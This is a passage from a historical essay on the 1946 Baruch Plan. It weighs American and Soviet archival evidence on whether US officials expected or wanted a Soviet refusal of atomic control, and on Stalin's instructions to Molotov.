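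In Bernstein's account, officials hoped to impress Moscow as an added benefit of using the bomb, and this hope gave them one more reason not to look for other ways of ending the war. He thought they would probably have reconsidered if they had expected the bombing to damage their plans for the peace.

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control much harder to achieve. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. Martin Sherwin observed in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both assumed an atomic attack would shock the Russians. They disagreed about whether the shock would make Moscow easier or harder to deal with.

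Sherwin is usually grouped with Bernstein, and they agreed about Roosevelt's influence on what followed. But Sherwin, like Alperovitz, thought that Truman made a real choice between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare, while Bernstein doubted that Truman saw much to decide. Something like the middle position has since become common among specialists. *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, a survey of the debate, reports that most diplomatic historians accept that both political and military factors influenced Truman. It would be odd if nobody in his government had considered the effect on the Soviet Union, but the evidence that this was the main reason for the bombing is much weaker.

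### Byrnes at the London meeting

The claim that Washington tried to use the bomb to extract concessions matters most for 1946, because a government that finds the bomb useful in negotiations has a reason to keep it.

The evidence from Potsdam mostly concerns Truman's mood. On 21 July Stimson brought him Groves's full report of the test, and wrote afterwards that it gave the President "an entirely new feeling of confidence". Churchill told Stimson the next day that Truman had stood up to the Russians emphatically and was "a changed man". But Truman mentioned the weapon to Stalin only in passing and did not call it atomic, which would be an unusual way to threaten him. Alperovitz's defenders can answer that the bomb had yet to be demonstrated over Japan. American Heritage published Truman's journal with comments by the historian Robert Ferrell, who pointed out how much Stalin still impressed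 Truman well into the conference.

The London meeting of foreign ministers is the better test of whether the United States used the bomb as leverage. It ran from 11 September to 2 October 1945, according to *First Session of the Council of Foreign Ministers*, a State Department record from the Office of the Historian. By then the world knew what the bomb could do, and Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes, who led the American side, wanted to have "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket during the conference". The line appears in a chapter of the Department of Energy history on the website of OSTI, the department's information office.

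Stimson was not a neutral witness, because he disagreed with Byrnes about policy. On 11 September he told Truman that he no longer believed the United States could use the bomb to make Russia a freer country. Davies had recorded Byrnes expressing similar views at Potsdam in July, and he also disagreed with them. Still, both men heard much the same thing from Byrnes several weeks apart, which is good evidence of what he hoped for, though it does not show what he did in London.

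Byrnes seems only to have joked about the bomb there. According to Ferrell's *Truman Foreign Policy*, Molotov asked Byrnes, more or less unprompted, whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that if Molotov did not stop stalling and get down to work, he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket and let you have it". Molotov and the interpreter laughed. Four nights later, after Byrnes gave a speech about harmony, Molotov complimented him by saying that he was gifted and also had an atomic bomb. At a cocktail party Molotov, who had been drinking heavily, toasted the bomb and added, falsely, "We've got it".

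OSTI's chapter places Molotov's question at a tense moment in the negotiations. Ferrell thought it was banter, and wrote that if this was atomic diplomacy, it was "deft to the point of being difficult to recognize". Molotov brought up the bomb first in all these exchanges, so it was clearly on his mind, and Byrnes hardly needed to mention it for it to have an effect. But the records don't show Byrnes ever telling the Soviet side to give way on a particular point or face the consequences.

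The Soviet side did not give way either. The ministers had met to prepare peace treaties with Germany's former allies. The United States and Britain would not discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had broadened their pro-Soviet governments. The Soviet Union wanted recognition for those governments, a share in controlling occupied Japan, and a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in what is now Libya.

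Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, published the cables that Stalin sent to Molotov during the meeting. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and the next day he wrote that they should not be afraid if the meeting ended without major decisions. Molotov had made one procedural concession on the opening day, when he let France and China join the discussion of all the treaties. Stalin reprimanded him for it on 21 September, and Molotov withdrew it the next day. When Byrnes offered a compromise on 26 September, Stalin told Molotov to stand completely firm even if the Americans made concessions. Stalin was content for the meeting to fail because he thought people would blame Byrnes.

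Pechatnov believes that Stalin was especially tough in London because he saw toughness as the best way to reduce the value of the American bomb. If so, the bomb had the opposite effect from the one Byrnes wanted. The explanation is plausible, but none of the London cables that Pechatnov quotes mentions the bomb, and Stalin hardly needed it as a reason to insist on friendly governments in Romania and Bulgaria. The bomb did not bring quick concessions in London, but it is harder to say whether it made Stalin less willing to compromise.

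### From leverage in 1945 to the offer of 1946

The London conference disillusioned Byrnes with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but it did not make him keen to negotiate about controlling it. On 10 October he told the secretaries of war and the navy that he would urge Truman to delay, saying that nobody yet knew enough about atomic energy or the future state of the world. In minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he recalled having "begged" Stimson, before the conference, not to recommend that the President raise international consultation in his message to Congress.

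In November Byrnes accepted a plan by Vannevar Bush to take the subject to the United Nations. OSTI's chapter suggests that he liked it partly because it spared him, for the time being, from dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance. Revisionists have found this change of course suspicious, since Truman had earlier seemed willing to approach Moscow first. Ferrell offered a domestic explanation: Truman would have had great trouble getting Congress and the public, and perhaps the British and Canadians, to accept direct talks. Polls from late September give his explanation some support. About 70 per cent of the public, and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries.

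The strongest reason here to doubt that the American offer was sincere is that Byrnes was still Secretary of State in 1946. He had wanted to use the bomb as an implied threat and then to put off talks about controlling it, and he asked Acheson to form a committee on the subject. His earlier views are a reason to look closely at what he wanted from that committee, but they do not settle whether the offer was sincere. He might have changed his mind after London, and other people wrote the proposals. Stimson had left office in September 1945, and neither Lilienthal nor Baruch had taken part in the talks at Potsdam or London.

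American officials could also have wanted leverage from the bomb and still been willing to give it up. On 6 June 1945 Stimson and Truman agreed that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on "quid pro quos", by which they meant settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. These were very demanding conditions for sharing atomic energy, but a government that sets conditions may well be prepared to share if they are met. In London, Byrnes hoped instead that the Soviets would give way because the Americans had the bomb, and that kind of leverage lasts only as long as the monopoly does. Writers on atomic diplomacy often treat the two kinds of leverage as the same, although only Byrnes's gives much reason to doubt a later offer to surrender the weapon.

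Bernstein faced a similar problem with Roosevelt and addressed it by examining what the President did. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the war ended. Bohr left the White House believing that Roosevelt agreed with him, as Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter had after making the same case. But Roosevelt took no step towards Bohr's programme and discussed it seriously with no colleague. In September he agreed with Churchill to keep the Soviet Union out and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets. Bernstein concluded that Roosevelt had probably been humouring his visitors.

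To connect the leverage of 1945 with the offer of 1946, historians would need evidence of what American officials did and wrote in 1946. The most direct evidence would be a paper in which Truman, Byrnes or Baruch wrote that the United States should keep its monopoly for diplomatic reasons and should therefore make an offer that Moscow would refuse. Officials seldom write such things down, so historians would be more likely to find that someone added a condition after advisers had warned that it would bring a refusal, and gave no convincing reason for it. Knowing whether Byrnes was still trying to gain from the bomb in other negotiations while Baruch was offering to give it up would also help. By contrast, plans for what to do if the Soviet Union accepted, such as a timetable for handing over the plants or for winning votes in the Senate, would be good evidence that the offer was sincere.

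## American records of 1946 on whether a refusal was expected or wanted

The State Department's 1972 volume of papers from 1946 includes notes that Baruch's staff made of their private conversations. Historians have read these papers very differently, partly because an American official could have had any of four attitudes to a Soviet refusal:

- *Expecting it*: he thought Moscow would probably say no, whatever he himself hoped for.
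- *Preferring it*: he would have been sorry to see the offer accepted.
- *Designing the terms to produce it*: he put in a condition because Moscow could not accept it.
- *Being content either way*: he saw an advantage for the United States in both answers.

An official who expects a refusal can still make a fair offer, and an official can prefer a refusal without changing the terms to get one. The offer would be a fake if officials designed the terms to produce a refusal. Being content with a refusal is less sinister, but it matters because an official who loses little by a refusal has little reason to improve the offer.

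Officials had no reason to hide that they expected a refusal, so the files contain many such predictions. They would have been more careful about writing down any wish for the negotiations to fail.

### Baruch's appointment and the President's backing

Truman named Baruch in March 1946 on the advice of Byrnes, and he served from April until the following January. Baruch had the confidence of conservative senators, whose votes any treaty would need. Lilienthal was appalled, and wrote in his diary that the job needed someone the Russians would not suspect of merely trying to put them in a hole.

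Truman and Lilienthal may both have been right about Baruch, since the reputation that made him useful in the Senate was also likely to make the Soviets distrust him. His appointment is poor evidence that Truman wanted a refusal, because a president who wanted a treaty would also have needed to get it through the Senate, and Baruch was a sensible choice for that.

Baruch chose most of his staff from business. John Hancock, his deputy, and Ferdinand Eberstadt were investment bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Bayard Swope had been a newspaper editor. They inherited most of their plan from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, including international ownership of the dangerous plants, the part that would have intruded most on Soviet life. The accusation that Baruch designed the plan to be refused therefore has to rest mainly on what he added.

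Truman took responsibility for the additions too, so the dispute about motives concerns him as well as Baruch. At a news conference on 20 June, a reporter asked whether Baruch had been under orders to use the Acheson report. According to the Truman Library's transcript (1946), Truman answered that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President". When another reporter asked about the Soviet proposal, Truman said only that he endorsed Baruch's, according to the same transcript as published by the American Presidency Project.

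### Who expected a refusal

Oppenheimer came to Baruch's home on 5 April to go over the report. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Oppenheimer's view that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". Oppenheimer still wanted the United States to make "an honorable proposal" and so find out whether the Soviets had the will to cooperate.

Oppenheimer's published account of 1948 makes a similar point about the Soviet system, but by then he knew how the negotiations had gone. Hancock's note shows that Oppenheimer already held this view ten weeks before Baruch's speech. He doubted that the Soviet government, as it then was, could tolerate the plan he had helped devise, but he recommended offering it anyway. He seems to have thought the Soviet answer was still uncertain, because testing Moscow's will to cooperate would have been pointless if he already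 knew the result.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had raised similar doubts a little earlier, in *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, a paper from early 1946. They reported that no realistic inspection system was yet in sight that could guarantee against secret bomb-making. They thought it unlikely that other countries would accept completely free inspection, or that any great power would trust reports by foreign inspectors. They also noted that foreign inspectors in American factories would threaten patents and commercial secrets.

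But the same paper argues that the United States should lead the effort to control atomic weapons. The planners' reason was self-interest, since atomic bombs work best against a country with concentrated industry, such as the United States. The paper calls for "all possible action" before other countries had their own bombs, because American influence would shrink with time. So the Joint Chiefs expected great difficulty and wanted control to succeed, at least in writing. They attached strict conditions, requiring effective safeguards before any disclosure of specialised technology and stating that progress "should not be hurried".

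The Joint Chiefs estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to produce atomic explosives if it had foreign help with equipment, and fifteen to twenty years without it. Their planners had consulted General Groves, who was known for his long estimates. Although the Soviet Union tested a bomb three and a half years later, anyone who believed the higher figure in 1946 could regard a Soviet refusal as disappointing but not urgent, because they would expect the American monopoly to last into the 1960s.

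By the autumn, Acheson was also pessimistic. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ross recorded three hours of his views on 2 November. Acheson said the Soviet Union was using the United Nations for its own purposes and did not accept its basic spirit. He thought the United States could either keep patiently trying to draw Moscow towards an accommodation or plan to "lick the hell out of them in 10 or 15 years". He said that Washington was committed to patience and should not reduce its efforts, but should be ready for them to fail.

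*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode might teach about governing later inventions, concludes that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. That fairly describes the general mood, but Acheson's remarks suggest that hope faded more slowly. In November he still thought a technical study of thirty to ninety days might show whether the two sides could settle their differences.

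### Where the punishments came from

Baruch's main addition was the set of penalties that no country could veto. If he designed anything to bring a refusal, it was probably this. Acheson claimed in his memoirs that he had warned Baruch beforehand that promising swift and sure punishment would add nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly prevent the Soviet Union from accepting one. Acheson was writing more than twenty years later and had every reason to remember being right. But he told Ross much the same thing in November 1946, so he did not invent the objection later.

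If Baruch did receive such a warning, any judgment of his motive depends heavily on whether he had a real reason to ignore it. He did, and several others shared it. Months before Baruch's speech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that sanctions were as vital as inspection, and that the United Nations probably could not apply them because of the veto. Hancock had also worried since April about how violators would be punished. Oppenheimer had assured him that Americans would act quickly if a country broke the agreement, but Hancock doubted it, because everyone had known that Germany and Japan were rearming before the war and the other powers had not prepared. He called this "the crux of the issue before us".

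Baruch asked seven senior officers for advice on 24 May. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told him in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief of the Army* that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make countries keep an atomic energy treaty. He wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to authorise atomic retaliation against a country that used the bomb unlawfully, and recognised that this meant removing the veto "on this one particular problem". He also expected difficulty in getting other countries to agree.

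The exception to the veto had respectable military support, and its supporters gave the same reason for it in private as Baruch gave in public. It may still have been a bad idea. Acheson's case against it, as Ross recorded it, was that no sheriff can arrest a great power. The violator every American had in mind was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, the world would divide into two blocs of roughly equal strength and go to war, the same prospect it faced without a treaty. Acheson therefore dismissed all the talk of enforcement as "paper talk" and said Baruch had led the United States into "an insoluble problem".

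If Acheson was right, Baruch endangered the agreement for a clause that protected nobody. But he could have been mistaken about the clause without using it as a pretext. Some of Baruch's staff seem to have had second thoughts. Acheson told Ross that Swope was sick of the subject and that the staff were looking for a way out, by arguing that the Charter's article on self-defence created a duty as well as a right. This is third-hand gossip, but men who had inserted the clause to ensure a refusal would have had no reason to look for a way round it.

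### What the United States had promised to give up

The delegation and a group of senior officers discussed the American bombs on 22 August, ten weeks after Baruch's speech. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy them. It had proposed only that they be "disposed of" at a late stage, under a treaty. The public seemed to think the country had agreed to destroy its bombs once the new Authority was working, and Turner thought this belief might be dangerous.

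Turner was right about the wording, since a country can dispose of bombs by giving them to someone else. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council's use. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not yet decided whether any bombs should exist anywhere. A government that had already planned for Soviet acceptance would presumably have answered that question before making the offer.

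The timetable was vague as well. General Ridgway wanted the United States to keep its bombs until every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. The Acheson committee had estimated that a well-equipped country could build its own bomb in about five years. The Soviet Union might therefore have waited as long for the Americans to disarm as it would have needed to build its own bomb, while foreigners surveyed its uranium. None of the Americans at the meeting seems to have pointed this out.

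Kenney also suggested that the Military Staff Committee, the United Nations body made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members, should certify when each condition had been met. The committee reported to the Security Council, so this would keep the veto, which Kenney saw as an advantage. Eberstadt liked the idea. Only the United States had bombs to surrender, so such a veto would have protected its stockpile. Some of the Americans who opposed a veto over punishment were therefore attracted to a veto over their own disarmament.

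Hancock was more careful, telling the officers that the United States could not decide by itself when to dispose of the bombs. The treaty, he said, would have to state the conditions for disposal and who would judge whether they had been met. Eberstadt objected to the stockpile Kenney wanted because he thought other nations would not accept it. He suggested passing the bombs from American trusteeship to a United Nations force and finally destroying them, keeping the risks "as balanced as possible" throughout. His objection suggests that he did not want a refusal, since the general's demand would have helped to produce one.

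The officers and the delegation also discussed where to put the Authority's plants, whether warships could use atomic engines and how to stop countries hoarding uranium. Turner was willing to open every American industrial plant to inspection if other countries did the same. The delegation needed proposals on stages for the Commission within a few weeks, which explains some of this detail. But the participants had no need to discuss warship engines in private just to keep up appearances, and the conversation reads like one among people who thought a treaty was at least possible.

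Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until Americans could be certain that no other country was able to arm against them. Historians usually trace this much-quoted line to a letter he wrote to Baruch on 10 July 1946. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* connects it with his rejection of the Gromyko proposal.

The second half of the sentence sets a condition for disarming, roughly the one Baruch had stated in public, so the sentence is not a flat refusal. Truman could have written it whether he wanted the plan to succeed or expected to keep the bomb forever. It does show that he was not prepared to disarm first and rely on Soviet promises.

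Leahy's advice is harder to reconcile with a serious offer. He wanted no limit on American bomb production until inspectors had tested a method of control and found that it worked, and until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. The treaties had nothing to do with atomic energy, but he thought the bomb would be an advantage in negotiating them, the kind of leverage Byrnes had hoped for in London. Waiting for the treaties could also have delayed a limit for a very long time, because the Allies did not sign a treaty with Japan until 1951 and never concluded an ordinary peace treaty with Germany.

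Baruch did not adopt the condition about peace treaties. The condition shows that the President's closest military adviser still saw the bomb as useful in other negotiations, and that Baruch could have asked for much more than he did.

### The uses of a refusal

In June some American diplomats were already considering what they might gain if the Soviet Union refused. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador in Moscow, thought Gromyko's proposal disingenuous and feared that it would win the Soviet Union moral leadership on the subject. In a telegram of 26 June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) suggested answering with an offer to discuss the control of all weapons, with unhampered inspection of military bases and factories. If the Soviets accepted, "well and good", but if they refused or equivocated, the world would see what their claims were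 worth.

Smith would clearly have been content either way, but he added that the United States should make the proposal only if it could do so "in all sincerity". He admitted that he could not judge how Americans would react to it.

His colleagues in Washington were unenthusiastic. Llewellyn Thompson, who ran the State Department's division for Eastern Europe, agreed that inspection was the basic issue and thought the idea might be worth trying if it would win back the moral high ground, but he warned that it might instead confuse matters. He was mostly judging the publicity, and we learn little from this about what he thought Stalin would do. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, passed on a more basic concern from the department's United Nations office that the United States itself might not want to agree to unhampered inspection. Doyle wanted the talks limited to the control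 of atomic energy, leaving out enforcement and general disarmament.

At least one office saw the risk that the other side might accept an offer made mainly to embarrass it.

At the August meeting, according to the State Department notes, Groves wanted the delegation to negotiate openly and patiently, so that everyone could see that Russia had received every chance to understand and accept the plan. He thought this essential "whether we felt that the Russians would accept it or not". If they refused, the United States could then, in his view, count on the support of the world, and especially of American scientists, for whatever it decided to do next.

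This is good evidence that Groves saw a use for a refusal, but weaker evidence that he wanted one, because a refusal would win over the scientists only if they thought the offer was fair. Being content with either answer therefore gave the Americans a reason to avoid outrageous terms, but no reason to find out what Moscow could accept, which was a separate question from what scientists and friendly governments would think reasonable.

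The delegation had no fallback plan. Groves thought that the alternative to a unanimous report was nothing at all. Eberstadt did not want even to consider a second plan, because he thought many people would then conclude that the Americans had "purposely put forward an original plan which was obviously unacceptable" and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. He treated this accusation as false and as one the delegation must not encourage, even though he was speaking privately to officers who would hardly have been shocked by an anti-Soviet alliance. This weighs against reading his concern as a sign of a guilty conscience. Baruch said he would be interested in another plan only if it were "stronger and better" than the first.

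Hancock explained that he had avoided the word "compromise" when replying to Gromyko's charge that the offer was take-it-or-leave-it. He wanted neither to seem rigid nor to suggest that the delegation would bend. It had "no intention whatever" of giving way on the basic principles, which he described as the minimum a workable system required. He was willing to accommodate other delegations on points the plan had not yet covered.

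The best reply to the charge that Baruch's team wanted to fail is that they believed they were proposing the most generous terms the country could safely offer, and said so with no foreigners present. The terms were generous compared with what Leahy and Kenney wanted. Senators pushed in the same direction as the officers. Baruch told the meeting that Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Democrat and Republican on foreign policy, had been most emphatic about proceeding by stages.

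This defence concerns only American safety. A government can sincerely believe that its terms are the least it can safely accept and still be wrong about whether the other side could safely accept them. If it has also decided in advance not to bargain, its sincerity makes little difference to the result.

A refusal would also do the United States little immediate harm. Time reported in May 1946 that Washington meant to "wait & see", and that American officials saw their possession of the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power. If the talks failed, the United States would remain the only country with the bomb until another built one. At the August meeting, however, Hancock worried that Americans might start to condemn the continued manufacture of bombs, and Groves thought it wise to head this off privately.

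### Forcing a vote

By October the quarrel over responsibility had become public. The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* recount that Henry Wallace, whom Truman had just dismissed as Secretary of Commerce, said Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse. On 28 October Baruch told Acheson that he wanted to force a decision in the Commission, an idea he had already raised with Truman and Byrnes.

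Acheson explained his doubts to Ross a few days later. He thought a vote might get in the way of Byrnes's negotiations with the other foreign ministers, and that the delegates might learn more from a technical study of each step in the production of atomic energy. He also doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and said he knew for certain that the British disagreed with Baruch's position. Benjamin Cohen, another senior State Department official, added that even governments that agreed with the Americans might not want to vote against the Russians.

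Herbert Marks, Acheson's assistant, argued strongly for a vote because he thought the Soviets would never accept international control with proper safeguards. The group compromised by agreeing to let Baruch have his vote, but as a way of taking stock and not as a final break. They also thought they needed to show Soviet intransigence more clearly. So some of the officials who most wanted to continue the talks were also thinking about who would be blamed.

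Within a week the plan became less confrontational. Lindsay (1946) wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation* that on 8 November he, Hancock and Acheson discussed an interim report that the whole Commission could accept. It would set out the points of agreement, the principles of the United States and its friends, and the position of the Soviet Union and Poland. The report would show the differences clearly without forcing the Soviets to take a public stand against the American proposals, and this "might make it easier for them to reverse their position at a later date".

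This memorandum is probably the strongest evidence in the 1946 papers against the idea that the whole administration was working to secure a Soviet refusal, because people who wanted one would not have planned to leave Moscow a way back. Hancock's part in the conversation also makes it harder to attribute all the gentleness to the State Department and all the rigidity to Baruch's team.

The delegation did not follow the plan for long. Baruch forced the December vote and got the ten votes that Acheson had doubted he would get. He had a practical reason for his end-of-year deadline, because Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were about to leave the Security Council, and therefore the Commission, on 31 December. But this does not explain why he gave up on a report that the Soviets could also accept. By then he apparently preferred a clear record of each country's position to continuing the talks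 through the winter.

That is a preference for a recorded refusal over an indefinite delay, not for refusal over acceptance, and it is weak evidence of what Baruch had wanted in June. His resignation a few days later is similarly hard to interpret. He told Truman that he believed his task was complete, though the only rival whose agreement mattered had abstained. That makes sense if he saw his task as getting the Commission to recommend the American plan, but not if his task was to get a treaty. His letter also gave a more routine reason, that disarmament was now mainly a matter for the Security Council, where the United States already had a representative.

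### What historians have made of these papers

Bernstein used the newly opened files in *The Quest for Security* (1974) and concluded that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required for an agreement. On this reading, American officials were trying to protect their country and could have brought about a refusal without wanting one. The meeting of 22 August fits this reading well, because the participants spent their time on how to avoid disarming too early and seldom considered how the same arrangements would look from Moscow.

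Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980), which Zaidi and Dafoe found the most detailed and reliable history of these events, puts more weight on the monopoly. Its title comes from Baruch's speech, in which he said that a country needs more than words before it gives up a winning weapon. Herken stresses how long American officials, Groves above all, expected the monopoly to last. If he is right, the Americans overestimated their bargaining position and so saw little need to bargain. The figure of fifteen to twenty years in the Joint Chiefs' paper supports him, although the paper also warns that the American lead would fade.

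Shane Maddock goes further in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) and calls the plan a propaganda ploy. He is right that officials saw its propaganda value, as Groves and Smith plainly did. But "ploy" also implies that publicity was the purpose and the terms were a means to it, which is hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's authorship of the main terms, Eberstadt's objection to a demand that other countries would reject, or the plan of 8 November. Maddock's description fits the last weeks of 1946 better than the spring.

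The papers show that the Americans did not confidently expect Stalin to accept their offer, and that they had not promised to destroy their bombs as soon as he signed. Nor did the government as a whole work towards a refusal, since its officials disagreed too much and too openly.

Baruch's private wishes are harder to determine. Hancock and Eberstadt did most of the delegation's talking in August, and Baruch's few remarks show that he would not soften the plan, but not whether he hoped it would succeed. He may have preferred a refusal all along, but the evidence fits at least as well with the view that he thought his terms were right, expected Moscow to reject them and did not much mind if it did.

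## Soviet archives on Stalin's aims and instructions

In 1946 American officials could only guess what Stalin had told his negotiators, and historians could do little better until the Soviet Union collapsed. Some of his instructions have now been published, along with a good deal about the Soviet bomb project, which he had made a national priority ten months before Baruch presented the American plan.

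### The decision to build a Soviet bomb

Stalin's atomic project started small, with a directive he signed in September 1942 to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. His scientists and spy reports had prompted him to act. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of the work. Two years later, Kurchatov complained to Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory". The Cold War International History Project (1994) printed his letter in a bulletin of newly opened records.

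The historian David Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), one of the first full histories of the Soviet atomic project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he estimated that the project employed about a thousand people, or fewer, in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

After Hiroshima, Stalin expanded the Soviet bomb project. On 20 August 1945 he signed a decree creating a Special Committee of nine people under Beria, two of them scientists, and a directorate to manage the plants needed for a bomb. Like the Americans, the Soviets pursued every known method of producing the nuclear explosive at the same time.

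On 25 January 1946 Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour, with Beria and Molotov present. According to Kurchatov's notes, which the Cold War International History Project also printed, Stalin told him to drop small-scale work and build "on a Russian scale", without looking for the cheapest methods. He promised the scientists cars and country houses. The war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country, yet officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" in their internal papers.

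The United Nations had created its Atomic Energy Commission the day before this meeting. The bulletin's editors take the notes as a sign that Stalin, "like many U.S. leaders", had little faith in the negotiations. That is a reasonable guess, but the printed extracts contain nothing about the United Nations, and there was no American plan yet. Molotov's presence is more informative, because he directed Soviet diplomacy on atomic control for the rest of the year and had heard Stalin promise the bomb builders almost anything they wanted.

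In June 1946 the Soviet Union had no working reactor and had only just begun to set up a laboratory to design the weapon. Its first reactor, a small experimental one, started up on 25 December, five days before the UNAEC's vote. Writers often illustrate the size of the Soviet project with a figure of more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for or mining uranium. Holloway takes that figure from official records for 1951, so it does not describe the project that Baruch's offer would have interrupted.

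### Would Stalin have stopped the project?

Stalin signed the August decree before anyone had made him an offer, so the faults of the Baruch Plan cannot have caused it. A better plan could at most have persuaded him to stop the work he had already ordered.

The two proposals of June 1946 would have affected the Soviet project very differently. Gromyko's draft treaty banned atomic weapons but not the plants that could make material for them. The Soviet Union had no bombs and was years away from having the material for one. It could have signed the treaty, watched the Americans destroy their bombs, and gone on building reactors and processing plants, ostensibly for atomic power. Stalin could therefore have sincerely wanted Gromyko's treaty without intending to slow Kurchatov's work at all.

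The Baruch Plan would have ended the Soviet Union's national atomic project, since an international Authority would have taken over the mines and the dangerous plants. Even the plan's early steps would have been uncomfortable for the Soviet government, which Holloway says did not know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from. It had some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and the use of a mine in Czechoslovakia that could not supply much. Soviet physicists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved about a year on the first reactor. Prospectors did not find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946.

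General Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium to be among the Authority's earliest tasks. It would have shown the Americans whether Groves was right and roughly how long their monopoly could last. Even with no bomb to hide, a Soviet official could have disliked the idea because it would reveal how little uranium the Soviet Union had.

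The project is therefore fairly strong evidence that Stalin would not have handed his atomic industry to an Authority on the terms Baruch offered. It is much weaker evidence that he would have refused inspection, because inspectors might have visited the plants without taking them over. A government that hopes for an agreement but does not count on one will also keep building in the meantime.

Soviet leaders did nothing to prepare their own public for an agreement on American lines. In November 1945 Molotov promised a Moscow audience, "we shall have atomic energy and many other things, too" (Resis 1988, *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*). In late April 1946 Smith reported from the American embassy in Moscow that nobody there had published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report or mentioned it in public. In June he noted that the Soviet press had printed most of Gromyko's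 speech without telling readers what Baruch had proposed. But Stalin did not need to win over voters or a Senate, and he could have changed the newspapers' line overnight.

### How inspection entered the Soviet proposals

Better evidence about Stalin's diplomacy became public in 2020, when the Wilson Center published eleven documents from his personal papers under the title *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The historian Sergey Radchenko had obtained them from a Moscow archive. Ten of them date from the last three months of 1946, when Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly and Stalin, who signed himself "Druzhkov", was on holiday at Sochi. The two men therefore had to put in writing what they would normally have settled in person.

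The title is a little misleading, since most of the cables concern a General Assembly resolution on reducing all kinds of armaments, which Molotov was handling himself. They touch only occasionally on Gromyko's dealings with Baruch in the UNAEC at the same time.

The push for inspection seems to have begun with Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and Beria, complaining that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and should be more active, as Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Skobeltsyn thought the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification in principle. He could have meant that Moscow ought to accept verification, or only that it ought to stop looking hostile to it. Beria ran the bomb project, and his Special Committee seems to have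 also helped instruct the delegation.

Molotov did not take the advice at once. On 27 October Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, asked Stalin to approve a four-point proposal for the General Assembly. It called for a general reduction of armaments and gave first priority to banning military uses of atomic energy. The Security Council was to carry this out, with every government's help. The proposal did not mention inspection or control. Stalin agreed.

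Stalin publicly called for strict international control the next day, in reply to one of thirty-one written questions from the American newspaperman Hugh Baillie. UPI (1946) reported that in other replies he denied having an atomic bomb and named Churchill as the foremost threat to peace. The call came soon after Skobeltsyn's letter, "presumably not by coincidence" in Holloway's view. He may well be right, though it is odd that Stalin called for strict control while approving a proposal that contained none.

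In his speech on 29 October, Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly and warned that the other side might find atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he also objected that the plan would upset the United Nations Charter by abandoning the unanimity of the great powers.

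On 7 November, Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* told Stalin that American delegates and newspapers were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals because they did not provide for international control. He suggested adding a fifth point to the existing four, to set up permanent control within the Security Council system, with "special inspection bodies" to check both the reduction of armaments and the atomic ban. He noted that earlier Soviet disarmament plans had included similar commissions, and that if the Assembly adopted the point, "more specific proposals" would have to follow.

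Bad publicity was the only reason Molotov gave. He was writing in cipher to Stalin, the one man he had to convince, and could have said so if he had thought inspection would make the Soviet Union safer. He also proposed inspection bodies before anyone had worked out what they would inspect. This is very strong evidence of why control entered the Soviet proposals in November 1946, but weaker evidence of what Moscow would have done if the Americans had taken up the fifth point and asked for details.

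### What Stalin approved

In his reply of 9 November, Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, Stalin agreed to control and inspection. He wanted control over the reduction of ordinary armaments to end once governments had made the reductions, because after that it would be "not to our advantage". Control over the atomic ban, he wrote, "can and should be constant".

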